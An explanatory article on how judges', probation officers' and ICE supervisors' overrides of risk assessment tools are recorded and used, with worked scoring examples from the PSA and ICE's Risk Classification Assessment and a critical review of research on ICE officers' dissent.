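# How officers' and judges' overrides change risk assessment tools in immigration and criminal justice

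## Risk tools and the people who can overrule them

A risk assessment tool, or risk tool, is a fixed procedure that turns facts about a person into a score, a risk level and usually a recommendation. Courts, probation offices and immigration authorities in the United States use risk tools when they decide whether to detain, release or supervise someone, and how closely to supervise them. Models that predict reoffending came into wide use in the early 1920s, according to *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015), and they still usually require the user only to add, subtract or multiply a few small numbers.

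A judge, probation officer or immigration supervisor can usually accept or reject a risk tool's advice, and lawmakers often require this discretion. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents that require or recommend such oversight. He traces them to a wish to combine the consistency of a rule with the flexibility of a person who can look at the case at hand. On his reading, most of the research suggests that people cannot reliably oversee an algorithm. Whether or not an override is right, it can also leave a record that the agency running the tool can use to change the tool.

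### From facts to a decision

This example applies the real scoring rules of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to an invented case to show the steps. Many American courts use the PSA soon after an arrest. It uses nine facts about a person to predict whether, before their case ends, they will miss a court hearing, face a new arrest, or face a new arrest for violence. The point values come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that supports courts in using the tool.

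Reed is 21, and the police have arrested him for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed a court hearing last year. He has no record of violence and has never served a sentence.

| Fact about Reed | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | none | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
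| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 |
| Score (total points) | 4 | 7 |
| Risk level (1 to 6) | 4 | 5 |

A separate count for violence gives him 2 points, and the tool raises a warning flag only at 4.

A separate table turns the predicted risk levels into a recommendation. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes the table that Dane County, Wisconsin, used at the time of the study, which the county has since changed. If both levels were below 5, the table recommended a signature bond, under which the person signs a promise and pays nothing up front. Otherwise it recommended cash bail. It also recommended cash bail in some cases regardless of the levels, such as those with the most serious violent charges. Reed has a 5, so the recommendation is cash bail. The judge reads it, hears from the lawyers, and decides.

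### Where a person can disagree

If the judge thinks cash bail is wrong for Reed, she may be disputing the facts, the risk level or the recommended action, which are quite different objections.

The PSA's guide defines a failure to appear as a missed hearing to which the court responded with a warrant or something similar. If the court issued no warrant when Reed missed his hearing, the failure to appear on his record is a mistake. Without it, his scores fall to 2 and 6, his levels fall to 3 and 4, and the recommendation becomes a signature bond. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbid scoring by hand, to avoid human error, and require courts to show the result for each of the nine factors on every report. This gives a judge or defence lawyer some chance of catching such an entry. Once someone corrects it, though, the judge follows the new recommendation, and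 her decision appears in the statistics as agreement with the tool.

People can also use the facts stage to resist a tool without visibly disagreeing with it. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites ethnographic studies in which police officers and legal professionals who felt threatened by new algorithms dragged their feet or manipulated the data to make the system useless.

The facts may also be right, but the judge may think that level 5 overstates the danger. She has some reason to be suspicious of the cutoff, because Reed would have scored two points fewer and landed on level 4 if the police had arrested him after his twenty-third birthday. Federal probation officers make similar judgments when they use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which gives people under supervision 0 to 18 points and sorts them into four levels. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) explain in *Risk Assessment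 Overrides* that officers may propose a different level if they think the score under- or overstates the risk. When officers did this at their own discretion, they most often cited substance abuse, in about a quarter of the cases with a coded reason. According to the study, the tool already covers some of the most common reasons. Presumably those officers either thought the tool gave too few points or counted the same fact twice, but we can't tell which from the reason alone.

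The judge may also accept level 5 and still reject cash bail. Perhaps Reed cannot pay and would lose his job if jailed, so she would rather release him with text-message reminders of his court dates. This is a dispute about policy, and greater predictive accuracy (how well scores match the outcome they are meant to predict) would not resolve it. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* states that the PSA itself does not recommend any action. Local officials draw up the table of actions, so two counties can attach different actions to the same score. The guide's sample tables leave out bail that a person must pay before release, partly because sound studies have not found that it improves court attendance or public safety.

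The same guide also gives an opposite example. A person with no criminal history whom prosecutors charge with a first-degree violent offence will score very low, and the table may then call for almost no conditions. Many places add an instruction to consider stricter conditions for such charges, which in effect addresses a foreseeable objection in the rules themselves. The guide warns them to keep the list of exceptions short, because too many would undermine the rule.

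These complaints need different fixes, since a wrong fact calls for better data entry, a wrong level for different points or thresholds, and a wrong action for a different table. If an agency records only that the judge disagreed, it cannot tell which fix to make.

### Dissent, overrides and how to count them

Dissent is a recorded disagreement with the tool, whether or not it changes the outcome. An override is a final decision that departs from the tool's recommendation or risk level. The two come apart wherever one person objects and another decides. In federal probation a supervisor must approve every override, so an officer whose request fails has dissented and overridden nothing. At US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), officers and supervisors could both enter written objections, while supervisors also had authority to decide differently, as Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The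 Human Factor*, explain. (They use "dissent" for both, though chiefly for supervisors' overrides.)

An override is upward if it imposes more restriction than the tool proposed and downward if it imposes less. If the judge gives Reed a signature bond, the override is downward.

Compliance is the share of recommendations that users follow, and the override rate is the share they override. Either figure can badly mislead readers who don't know which kind of recommendation it covers. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 to release and 900 to detain, and officers override half of the release recommendations and none of the detention recommendations. The overall override rate is 5%, and an administrator who saw only that number would conclude that officers nearly always agree with the tool, even though they reject its advice to release as often as they follow it.

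The problem gets worse if the administrator then tries to lower the override rate. She could change the rules so that the tool recommends release in only 20 of the 1,000 cases. If officers still refuse half the release recommendations and accept every recommendation to detain, the overall override rate drops from 5% to 1%, and releases drop from 50 to 10.

Federal probation is a milder real case. Cohen and colleagues studied 259,571 people and found an override rate of 10.6%, under a policy that overrides should be relatively rare. Their counts imply a rate of about 15.5% for people the tool rated low risk and about 0.15% for people it rated high risk, where officers overrode the level of only 33 people out of some 22,000. Part of this difference arises because officers can't move anyone down from the lowest level or up from the highest. But they could move people on the two middle levels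 either way, and almost all of those overrides raised the risk level. Across all levels, roughly 99% of overrides raised it.

Compliance also does not measure influence, because a judge who never looks at a recommendation still counts as complying whenever her own decision matches it. Pruss interviewed judges in Pennsylvania about a sentencing tool that advises them when to seek more information about a defendant, and found that they overwhelmingly ignored it.

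### Hand-set points and trained models

How disagreement changes a tool depends on where the tool's numbers come from. In the oldest tools, people chose the points by hand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives the example of the Burgess parole model of 1928, in which being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant" raised a person's predicted chance of violating parole. With a points table, disagreement changes the tool only when someone makes a scoring edit, which is a change to the factors, the points, the thresholds, or the table that maps risk levels to recommendations. Without such an edit, a person with the same factors as Reed would still get 7 points, no matter how many judges had overridden the tool's recommendation.

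Overrides can also change a tool when it is retrained on records of their results. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a tool used at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The hotline is outside criminal justice but has the same sequence of score, advice and human choice. The tool scores each call from 1 to 20 with models trained on the county's records from April 2010 to July 2014. Among other things, it predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home, which depends partly on the agency's own decisions. Suppose hotline workers keep investigating a kind of family that gets low scores, and some of those investigations end in a placement. If the county later retrains the model on the newer records, families of that kind may score higher, although no one set out to raise their scores. *When Predictions Shape Reality*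 (2026) calls this a model feedback loop, in which the training data depend on decisions that people made based on the model's earlier predictions.

Overrides change a tool less directly when it predicts missed hearings or new arrests. They help decide who is released, and only people who are released can miss a hearing, so overrides affect which outcomes are available to train the next model (the problem of selective labels).

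*Humanwashing* (2026) points out that the decision systems now in use run on models whose training is already over, so an override doesn't change later scores unless someone retrains the model. The person who retrains it may never notice that officers' overrides changed a score, whereas a person who edits a points table must choose the new number and can be asked why.

In practice, the line between points chosen by people and points derived from statistics is blurry. According to the PSA's guide, its points follow the strength of each factor's statistical relationship with the outcome, though they look like numbers a committee chose. To understand how dissent affects a tool, it is more important to know who can change its numbers now, and on what evidence, than how the numbers arose.

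### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias, a term from psychology, is the tendency to follow a tool even when available information would show that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide it into errors of commission, such as setting cash bail for Reed because of the false entry when the court file shows no warrant, and errors of omission, such as missing a real danger because the tool didn't flag it.

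In algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, people stop using a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when it predicts better than they do. Researchers have mostly found this in forecasts of human behavior, where any method will often be wrong. But people may also neglect a tool for other reasons. According to Pruss, the Pennsylvania judges neglected theirs less because they distrusted algorithms than because of local court habits, poor communication, and changes that had left the tool providing little useful information.

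An agency cannot tell from the override rate alone how good its tool is or how well staff use it. A low rate could mean that the tool is good or that its users are credulous, and a high rate could mean that the tool is bad or that its users are stubborn. In Allegheny County, the highest-scoring calls carried a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. Staff still investigated only 66% of them. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as a sign that the workers were not following the tool blindly, which seems fair, but it took other evidence to show whether the workers had rejected the right calls.

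### The loop from dissent to new rules

These steps form a loop. The tool makes a recommendation, an officer or judge disagrees, and the agency records the disagreement. Administrators read the record and change the tool's scoring. The tool then produces different recommendations, and people make new decisions in response.

In Reed's county, judges might keep refusing to set cash bail for people on level 5. The county's policy team could notice and redraw the table so that level 5 leads to a signature bond. The next defendant like Reed would get that recommendation, and the judge would agree. Compliance would go up, even though the accuracy of the underlying prediction hadn't changed.

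Administrators have a practical reason to use overrides to guide changes to a tool. An override is on file the same day, while Cohen and colleagues had to follow people for 24 months to count their new arrests. Outcome data may also be inconclusive. In Dane County the same facts always produced the same recommendation, so the records could not show directly what a different rule would have done. Ben-Michael and colleagues built a method to work around this and applied it to 1,891 cases, but their results on the choice between cash bail and a signature bond were still too noisy to justify changing the rule.

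The loop can lead towards leniency, as in Reed's county, or towards detention. Evans and Koulish (2020) obtained ICE's scoring rules through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. They report in *Manipulating Risk* that the agency altered its tool so that supervisors would override it less often, and that the changes moved people from low risk to moderate. Supervisors then worked from the altered recommendations, and whether they agreed was recorded too.

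## How ICE's detention tool reaches a recommendation

The Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) is the points-based tool that ICE uses to recommend whom to detain and whom to release. ICE built it after a critical review of its detention system, *Immigration Detention Overview and Recommendations* (Schriro, 2009). Immigration detention is civil, so the government may use it to make sure people attend their hearings and leave when ordered, or to protect the public, but not to punish anyone. The review found that ICE was nonetheless holding about 31,000 people under standards written for people awaiting criminal trial, mostly in buildings designed as jails and prisons. Most of these people were classed as "low custody", meaning they had little propensity for violence.

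Schriro, who had just run ICE's detention planning office, also found that officers had little written guidance on decisions such as how high to set a bond. Headquarters issued instructions by memo and later revised some of them only orally. Whether someone could live at home under supervision depended partly on how far that home was from a field office. She recommended a uniform detention policy and a "validated risk assessment instrument" calibrated for immigrants in the United States. Validating an instrument means checking its scores against what people did, for instance whether those with high scores missed more hearings. She wanted the instrument to help choose who should go into supervision programmes, but the one ICE adopted also covers detention, bond amounts and the security level of people in custody.

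ICE's director, John Morton, told Congress that the new tool, the RCA, would make custody decisions more transparent and uniform. American officials told the United Nations refugee agency that officers would use it to identify vulnerable people and keep them out of detention unless a statute required detaining them. But any risk tool could have only a limited effect, because by Schriro's count 66% of the people in ICE's custody were held under laws that made detention mandatory.

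### Who gets a score

ICE first tried the RCA in its Baltimore and Washington offices in July 2012 and had extended it nationwide by the end of January 2013. From then on, officers had to complete one for nearly every adult they took into custody, or between 350,000 and 450,000 people a year, according to Evans and Koulish. Officers could skip the assessment for people in mandatory detention who would probably leave the country within five days, and for people whom ICE chose not to charge. Evans and Koulish's article is also the source for the scoring rules below.

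Mandatory detention covers several groups, including recent arrivals in expedited removal (a fast deportation process without a hearing before a judge), people who came back after a deportation, some people with a final removal order, and people whom ICE charges as removable for certain crimes. For everyone else, detention is discretionary, so ICE may hold them, release them under supervision, or set a bond they must pay to get out.

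The tool matters most in discretionary cases. Someone whom ICE detains can ask an immigration judge to reconsider, but the hearing isn't automatic, the wait can last weeks, and many detainees have no lawyer. Since 2001, judges had denied bond in about 54% of these hearings. Evans and Koulish conclude that the RCA's initial recommendation often determines whether someone stays in detention.

### Vulnerability and mandatory detention

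ICE used the original version of the RCA from July 2012 to January 2014. Before opening it, an officer updated the person's criminal and immigration records in ICE's databases, and the tool filled in many of its fields from those records. The officer filled in the rest through an interview.

The officer first checked whether the person had a "special vulnerability". These vulnerabilities included serious physical or mental illness, disability, pregnancy, nursing, sole care of a child or elderly person, a risk of harm because of sexual orientation or gender identity, and having survived torture, sexual abuse, violent crime or trafficking. Old age counted only if it had made the person infirm. On-screen prompts suggested questions, such as whether the person had been in hospital in the past six months.

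A vulnerability did not add or subtract points, but it removed detention from the possible recommendations unless the person was in mandatory detention. The tool then recommended release if both risk levels were low and otherwise left the choice to a supervisor. In one such case in the training material, the officer recommended release for a man with diabetes and kidney problems, but the material said that other officers need not reach the same result and that each field office would influence the decision.

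The tool then checked whether detention was mandatory by looking at the immigration charges ICE had entered, not directly at the person's convictions. If ICE had not charged someone as removable for a listed crime, the tool treated the case as discretionary even when the conviction was on file. It recommended detention without bond for anyone whose charges made detention mandatory and anyone who had returned after a deportation, regardless of their scores.

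This part of the tool also seems to have contained a legal mistake. Evans and Koulish found that the programmers had put violations of a protection order on the mandatory list, although Congress had not. They think thousands of people may have received a no-bond recommendation as a result, but give no count. An officer who trusted the label would have had no obvious reason to object.

### Public safety points

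The public safety score came mostly from criminal records. An offence that had added points at one step could not add more at a later one.

| What the tool scored | Points |
|---|---|
| Offence behind the current arrest: low, moderate, high or highest severity | 2, 4, 6 or 7 |
| The same, if it was driving under the influence (DUI) or domestic violence | 7 |
| Other DUI or domestic violence charges or convictions: one, or two or more | 7 or 11 |
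| Most serious remaining conviction, if under five years old: low, moderate, high or highest severity | 2, 4, 6 or 7 |
| The same, if over 15 years old | 0, 1, 5 or 5 |
| Any further convictions, by number and type | 1 to 4 |
| Two or more remaining charges for violent crimes, by age | 1 to 5 |
| Open warrant for a violent crime | 5 |
| Past breach of supervision, or escape from a non-secure facility | 4 (3 from November 2012) |
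| Past escape from a secure facility, or an attempt (replaces the row above) | 7 |
| Suspected gang affiliation | 7 |

A total of 0 to 4 was low risk, 5 to 11 was medium, and 12 or more was high.

The tool counted charges without convictions for the current arrest and for DUI and domestic violence. It counted pending and dropped charges, but not dismissed ones. Some severity ratings were surprising. The tool rated drug possession and most traffic offences as low severity, and petty larceny and illegal entry as moderate.

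DUI and domestic violence were also officially low-severity offences, but a special rule gave them 7 points, as many as intentional homicide. The tool did not apply this rule when recommending how secure a detained person's housing should be, and instead scored the same offences at their ordinary severity. Evans and Koulish infer that the designers knew the 7 points overstated the danger. That inference may be hasty, since a drunk driver could be a serious danger on the road but very little danger in a dormitory. Still, treating one DUI charge like a homicide charge would require evidence.

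### Flight points

For flight risk, the tool added points for signs that someone might abscond and subtracted them for ties to the community. The officer gathered most of this information in the interview.

| What the tool scored | Points |
|---|---|
| Final removal order with no appeal pending | +5 |
| Past voluntary returns or departures: one or two, or three or more | +2 or +5 |
| No stable address | +2 |
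| No established family or community support | +2 |
| Drug use: past, or current | +1 or +2 |
| False identity documents, for each false name | +1, up to +2 |
| Fled after an earlier removal order | +1 |
| Broke the terms of a bond | +1 |
| Breached immigration supervision, or had it revoked | +1 each |
| Walked away from a non-secure facility or supervision programme | +1 |
| Spouse or child who is a US citizen | −2 |
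| Pending application for an immigration benefit | −2 |
| US military service, own or spouse's | −2 |
| Lives with immediate family | −1 |
| Six months or more at the same address | −1 |
| In school or training | −1 |
| Permission to work | −1 |
| Property or considerable assets in the community | −1 |
| A lawyer | −1 |
| Valid government identification | −1 |
| Removal order under appeal | −1 |
| No citizen spouse or child, but other family nearby | −1 |

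A score of −5 or lower was low risk, −4 to +1 was medium, and +2 or higher was high.

Someone with no points in either direction started at medium risk and needed several ties to reach low. Having no stable address added 2 points, while having fled an earlier removal order added only 1. Lacking a stable address may predict missed hearings better than a history of flight does, but the table includes no evidence of this.

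### The table and the bond formula

The RCA combined the two levels in a three-by-three table. For people whom the law did not require ICE to detain, and who had no special vulnerability or final removal order, the original table was:

| | Low public safety risk (0 to 4) | Medium public safety risk (5 to 11) | High public safety risk (12 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low flight risk (−5 or lower)** | Release | Supervisor to determine | Detain, eligible for bond |
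| **Medium flight risk (−4 to +1)** | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine | Detain, eligible for bond |
| **High flight risk (+2 or higher)** | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain, eligible for bond |

"Supervisor to determine" means the tool makes no recommendation and a supervisor chooses. "Release" means release under some level of ICE supervision, without a bond. The tool used the same table for people who had a final removal order but had never left the country, except that it recommended detaining them without bond wherever it would have offered others a bond.

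Only one of the nine cells leads to release, the one for people rated low on both scales. Early in 2013, just after the national rollout, the tool recommended release for 0.8% of the people it processed.

Where the table allowed a bond, the tool also proposed an amount:

Bond = ($1,000 × public safety score) + ($1,000 × flight score)

A negative flight score reduced the bond. The formula did not account for what a person could afford. Owning property took a point off the flight score, which lowered the bond by $1,000.

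### Scoring one person

Mateo is an invented example. In March 2013 the police stop him for driving without a licence and ICE takes him into custody. He has one earlier conviction, for the same offence three years earlier. He entered the country without permission in 2004 and had no contact with ICE until now. He has lived in the same flat for four years with his wife and their US-born daughter. He has valid government identification but no lawyer or permission to work.

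He is healthy, and his wife also looks after the child, so the officer records no vulnerability. ICE charges him only with being in the country unlawfully, which does not make detention mandatory.

| Fact about Mateo | Public safety points | Flight points |
|---|---|---|
| Current charge, low severity | 2 | none |
| Earlier conviction, low severity, under five years old | 2 | none |
| Lives with immediate family | none | −1 |
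| Six months or more at the same address | none | −1 |
| Daughter is a US citizen | none | −2 |
| Valid government identification | none | −1 |
| Score | 4 | −5 |
| Risk level | Low | Low |

The tool recommends release, but both of Mateo's scores are just below the medium range. A third traffic conviction would raise his public safety score to 5, which is medium. If he had left his identification at home and the officer gave him no credit for it, his flight score would be −4, also medium. In either case the tool would make no recommendation and a supervisor would decide.

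Now suppose the police had charged him with DUI instead. The current charge would give him 7 points, for a public safety total of 9. ICE's training material also told officers to look at DUI charges when judging a history of substance use, so he could also gain a flight risk point, for a total of −4. The DUI charge would then raise both of his risk levels to medium.

If he had the same driving record but lived alone with no stable address and no family or community support, he would lose the four points for family and address and gain four. His flight score would be a high +3, and the recommendation would be detention with a bond of $7,000 ($4,000 for public safety and $3,000 for flight).

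### The officer and the supervisor

The officer who ran the assessment marks whether he agrees with the tool's recommendation and, if not, gives his reasons. A supervisor then makes the final decision and must type a justification if it differs from the recommendation.

The supervisor's screen shows basic details about the person, whether the person has a vulnerability or a mandatory charge, the two risk levels and the recommendations. An alert icon appears if the person has a criminal history. She can open the individual factors, but she doesn't have to. In Mateo's case she would see two low ratings and the alert icon, and would have to look further to learn that the criminal history was a driving offence.

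She also has to explain her decision only if the tool makes a recommendation and she departs from it. If she detains Mateo when the tool recommends release, she has to give a reason, and the decision counts as an override. If he scored one point higher on either scale, she could detain him without giving a reason, and the records would show no override. Later versions of the tool moved some of these boundaries, which changed both what the tool recommended and what supervisors had to explain.

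ICE knew that the RCA left out relevant facts, so some overrides were bound to happen. These facts included threats to national security, eligibility for the visas that protect victims of crime or trafficking, having arrived as a child, and holding a nationality that makes deportation unlikely. Officials told supervisors to consider these facts themselves, using a list linked on the screen. A supervisor who released someone because his home country would not take him back might still agree with the points the RCA assigned.

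After the decision, the officer prints a summary for ICE's files. ICE does not give it to the detained person, his lawyer or the immigration judge at a bond hearing. Catching a false entry therefore depends on ICE's own staff, which is not the case with the PSA.

### Local policy came first

ICE let its field offices keep their existing customs on detention and bond. A guide for the first users said that the RCA did not replace local bond guidance and discretion. Evans and Koulish write in one place that the training told supervisors they could override the tool based on local policy, and in another that it instructed them to do so when the two conflicted. The difference may not have mattered much in practice. ICE told the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, that supervisors in some places might be "continually required to override" recommendations for certain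 groups.

ICE gave DUI cases as an example. Some field offices automatically detained anyone they encountered for DUI, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. For someone with a public safety score of 7 and a flight score of +2, the RCA's formula would give a bond of $9,000. A supervisor in either kind of office would have had to override that recommendation to follow office policy, even if she agreed with it.

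Two people with identical scores could face different rules in different cities, which made decisions less uniform than promised. These differences also make it hard to interpret the early overrides, which affected about a quarter of recommendations by February 2013, as judgments about the people being assessed.

### How the rules became public, and what was missing

None of these points or thresholds was public when ICE introduced the tool. Koulish and a colleague, Mark Noferi, began requesting records in 2011 and received short printouts of individual results that showed the risk levels but not how the tool had reached them. In autumn 2014 Evans, Koulish and three others filed five broader requests. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, replied that it had no records on how the tool scored risk or identified mandatory detention.

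They sued in February 2016 and reached a settlement on 19 January 2017, the day before the first Trump administration took office. They did not receive the full scoring rules until May 2018. Evans and Koulish have since put the released files online, including the training course and a spreadsheet of the values used in the tool's rules.

They had also asked for the data that justified the choice of factors and their weights. They received nothing that showed where the weights came from or that ICE had adjusted them based on whether people fled or committed crimes. ICE claimed in its user guide that the method followed current industry standards for risk assessment, but the released files did not explain those standards. Nothing in the release showed that ICE had built the validated instrument Schriro had asked for.

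Under the settlement, the department certified that it had handed over everything it had on certain subjects, including guidance on when supervisors may override. Validation was not one of those subjects, so the department could have a validation study that it never produced. The absence of a study is therefore weaker evidence than the absence of a document on a subject the certification covered. It would be odd to withhold a good validation study, though, since it would have been the best available defence of the tool.

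## What ICE officers' dissent shows

ICE recorded when its staff disagreed with the RCA. Koulish and Calvo used those records to study whether officers objected more often to low risk ratings than to high ones, and whether the difference changed with workload and politics.

Their data cover 1.4 million cases from July 2012 to October 2016, but only about half were decisions to detain or release someone. Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, counted 744,474 such decisions in what appears to be the same file. Most of the other records were about how secure a detained person's housing should be. After removing duplicates and incomplete records, they had 454,891 detention decisions left.

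ICE went through 19 versions of the RCA in this period. Koulish and Calvo's main models use cases from two of them. Version 2.3 was in use around the 2012 presidential election and for about a year afterwards, and the version 6.3 cases date from May 2015 to 30 October 2016. Within each version the points and thresholds stayed fixed, so the same recorded facts always produced the same rating.

Their 2019 working paper gives the detailed results. The 2021 journal article uses the same comparison and method, and argues that wider gaps in dissent led ICE to make the scoring stricter.

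### Measuring punitive bias

Koulish and Calvo define punitive bias as a greater readiness to dissent from low public safety ratings than from high ones, regardless of the person's flight rating. They leave out everyone with a medium public safety rating. Under version 2.3, staff dissented in 32.6% of cases with a low rating and 17.8% of cases with a high one, a gap of 14.9 points before rounding.

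They don't count the whole gap as bias, because the two groups of cases may differ in other ways. To account for those differences, they use the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a method best known from research on pay gaps. An economist might use it to estimate how much of the pay gap between men and women is associated with differences in education, and how much remains between men and women with the same education.

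The method first estimates, separately for each group, how strongly dissent goes with each measured feature of a case. It then splits the gap in two:

Gap = (X_low − X_high) × b_high + X_low × (b_low − b_high)

X is the average value of a feature in a group, and b is how much that group's dissent rate changes with the feature. With several features, the analyst adds up their terms, along with a baseline rate for each group. The first part is the "explained" gap, which would exist even if officers treated both groups the way they treat highly rated cases. The second part is "unexplained" and arises because officers respond differently to the same features in the two groups. Koulish and Calvo call it punitive bias.

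Suppose the only feature is a high flight rating, which half of the low-rated cases and a fifth of the high-rated cases have. Suppose also that officers dissent in high-rated cases 5% of the time, plus 10 points if the flight rating is high, and in low-rated cases 10% of the time, plus 20 points if the flight rating is high. The average dissent rate is then 20% in low-rated cases and 7% in high-rated cases, a gap of 13 points. The difference in flight ratings explains 3 of those points (0.3 × 10). The other 10 are unexplained: 5 come from the higher baseline in low-rated cases and 5 from officers' stronger reaction to flight risk in those cases (0.5 × 10).

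The real models include the person's flight risk rating, the ICE office, its total caseload, its number of cases at different risk levels, and the number of days to the nearest presidential election.

| | Version 2.3 | Version 6.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent on low public safety ratings | 32.6% | 20.3% |
| Dissent on high public safety ratings | 17.8% | 1.7% |
| Gap | 0.149 | 0.186 |
| Explained by the features in the model | 0.102 | 0.087 |
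| Unexplained ("punitive bias") | 0.047 | 0.099 |

The unexplained part roughly doubled, from just under a third of the gap to just over half. Koulish and Calvo warn that the two samples aren't directly comparable. When they pooled them, the gap was 21.6 points, wider than in either version alone, because most of the low ratings came from the earlier version, when staff objected more to ratings of every level, and most of the high ratings came from the later one.

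The caption to one of the working paper's charts gives different gaps, 12 points for version 2.3 and 16 for version 6.3, apparently because two rates were swapped. The 12 points are how much dissent from low ratings fell between the two versions, and the 16 points are how much dissent from high ratings fell. The gap still widened, because dissent from high ratings almost disappeared while dissent from low ratings fell by less.

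### Who dissented, and in which direction

The working paper is also unclear about whose dissent it measures. Its definition of dissent chiefly covers supervisors' overrides, but its equations and charts refer to officers' dissent. The measured rates are close to ICE's override rate in early 2013, which was about a quarter, so the variable may count overrides, though the similarity doesn't prove it. If it does count them, the results are weaker evidence of the attitudes of the officers who ran the assessments.

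A more serious problem is that the measure records whether someone dissented but not what they wanted instead. Koulish and Calvo treat dissent from a low rating as a wish for a tougher outcome and dissent from a high rating as a wish for a more lenient one. But staff were responding to a recommendation, which also depended on flight risk. In version 2.3, a person with a low public safety rating and a high flight rating usually got a recommendation of detention with a bond. An officer who dissented could have wanted no bond, a different amount, or release.

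The same is true of high ratings. Under version 2.3, these also usually led to detention with a bond, so an officer who wanted to hold the person without one had to object. By version 6.3, according to Koulish and Evans, the tool recommended detention without bond for everyone with a high public safety rating, so the strictest officers no longer had a reason to object. Some of the 17.8% dissent on high ratings under version 2.3 may have been punitive as well, though the measure subtracts it as lenient. If so, the 4.7-point figure understates how punitive staff were in the early period, and part of the later increase comes from the change in the tool's table.

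Low ratings under version 6.3 are just as hard to interpret. That version recommended release only for people rated low on both public safety and flight risk. By Koulish and Evans's counts for the period after February 2015, at most 23% of people with a low public safety rating also had a low flight rating. For most of the others, the tool either made no recommendation or recommended detention because the law required it. If the 20.3% dissent rate consisted entirely of objections to release, staff must have rejected most of the release recommendations they saw. That would be a much starker finding than the gap suggests. Otherwise, some staff may have dissented in favor of leniency. The working paper does not explain how it counts cases in which the tool made no recommendation.

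### Caseloads

Koulish and Calvo expected officers' judgment to depend partly on the other cases they saw. They imagine an officer in Phoenix who reads the file of a non-violent person with two low ratings, agrees with the tool, and then reads the file of a violent sex offender. If he had read the files in the other order, he might have been less willing to accept the low ratings. The idea draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. Koulish and Calvo did not observe the order in which officers read files, so they used the mix and number of cases in each office instead.

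A larger total caseload reduced the unexplained gap under version 2.3, contributing −10.0 points, but increased it under version 6.3, contributing +12.5 points. Koulish and Calvo had given reasons to expect either effect. Busy officers might not bother to write an objection, or they might read less carefully and rely more on their fears. Because this account allows for both effects, finding one of each gives it little support.

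The figures for the mix of cases also have a technical problem. Under version 2.3, an office's number of cases with high flight ratings and its number with low public safety ratings have a correlation of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It is hard to separate the effects of variables this closely correlated, and the estimates tend to be large and cancel out. Here, the estimates are −33 points of the explained gap for one variable and +45 for the other, although the whole gap is only 15 points.

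The effect of the person's own flight rating also reversed, with a high rating increasing the unexplained gap under version 2.3 and decreasing it under version 6.3. Koulish and Calvo suggest that officers had learned to see low flight risk as a sign of danger, because by then people with high public safety ratings often had low flight ratings. The tool's own table could account for at least part of the change. The tool had recommended detention with a bond for someone with a low public safety rating and a high flight rating, but version 6.3 usually made no recommendation in such cases, so staff had nothing to dissent from.

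### Elections and the lawsuit

Officers' dissent rate also changed while the scoring rules stayed the same. Under version 2.3, the overall rate fell from about 30% to just over 15% in the year after the 2012 election. Under version 6.3, it rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached, because officers dissented more often from low ratings. Koulish and Calvo estimate that the unexplained gap was about 9 points smaller at the average distance from the 2012 election than it would have been on election day, and about 10 points smaller for 2016. They interpret this as a political cycle in punitive bias.

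The evidence from 2012 is weak because most of version 2.3's run came after the election, just as offices around the country were starting to use the RCA. The researchers acknowledge that dissent could have fallen because officers were getting used to the tool. That can't explain the rise in dissent in 2016, which is better evidence for their view. But the number of cases per office was also rising in 2016, and its correlation with distance from the election is −0.85. More people with low public safety ratings and high flight ratings were also entering the system. The model is meant to adjust for both changes, but a single election campaign provides little data for doing so.

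Koulish and Calvo also cite a lawsuit, *Crane v. Napolitano*, as evidence of what ICE's staff thought. A group of ICE agents sued the Obama administration in 2012 over a programme that protected people from deportation if they had arrived as children, and over an instruction to concentrate on people with criminal records. The agents claimed these policies required them to break the law. Some of them worked in the branch of ICE that ran the RCA. Their lead lawyer, Kris Kobach, was an informal adviser to Mitt Romney, Obama's opponent in that year's election. The officers' union reportedly also discouraged agents from attending training on the enforcement memos.

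Some agents strongly opposed the administration's policy, and the union was willing to act on that opposition. But this evidence doesn't show how common the view was among the people whose dissent appears in the data. An officer could also object to the enforcement memos and still agree with the tool's recommendation about a particular person.

### The days after the union endorsed Trump

On Monday 26 September 2016 the officers' union announced its support for Donald Trump. According to Koulish and Evans, this was the first time it had endorsed a presidential candidate. Koulish and Calvo looked at the 44 days from 4 September to 18 October, when the tool gave 5,060 people a low public safety rating and staff dissented in 1,319 of those cases (26%). The dissent rate was 43.5% on the Tuesday after the announcement and 53.1% on the Wednesday.

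The jump looks too large to be chance. An average day had about 115 low-rated cases, and if these were independent, chance would seldom move the daily rate more than about 8 percentage points from its average. The weekly pattern under version 6.3, when dissent tended to be highest on Thursdays and lowest on Fridays, doesn't explain the jump either. But the cases may not have been independent. If one office processed a large group of similar people that week and dissented in every case, the national rate could jump without any change in officers' attitudes elsewhere. A breakdown by office would help to rule this out, but the working paper doesn't give one for those days.

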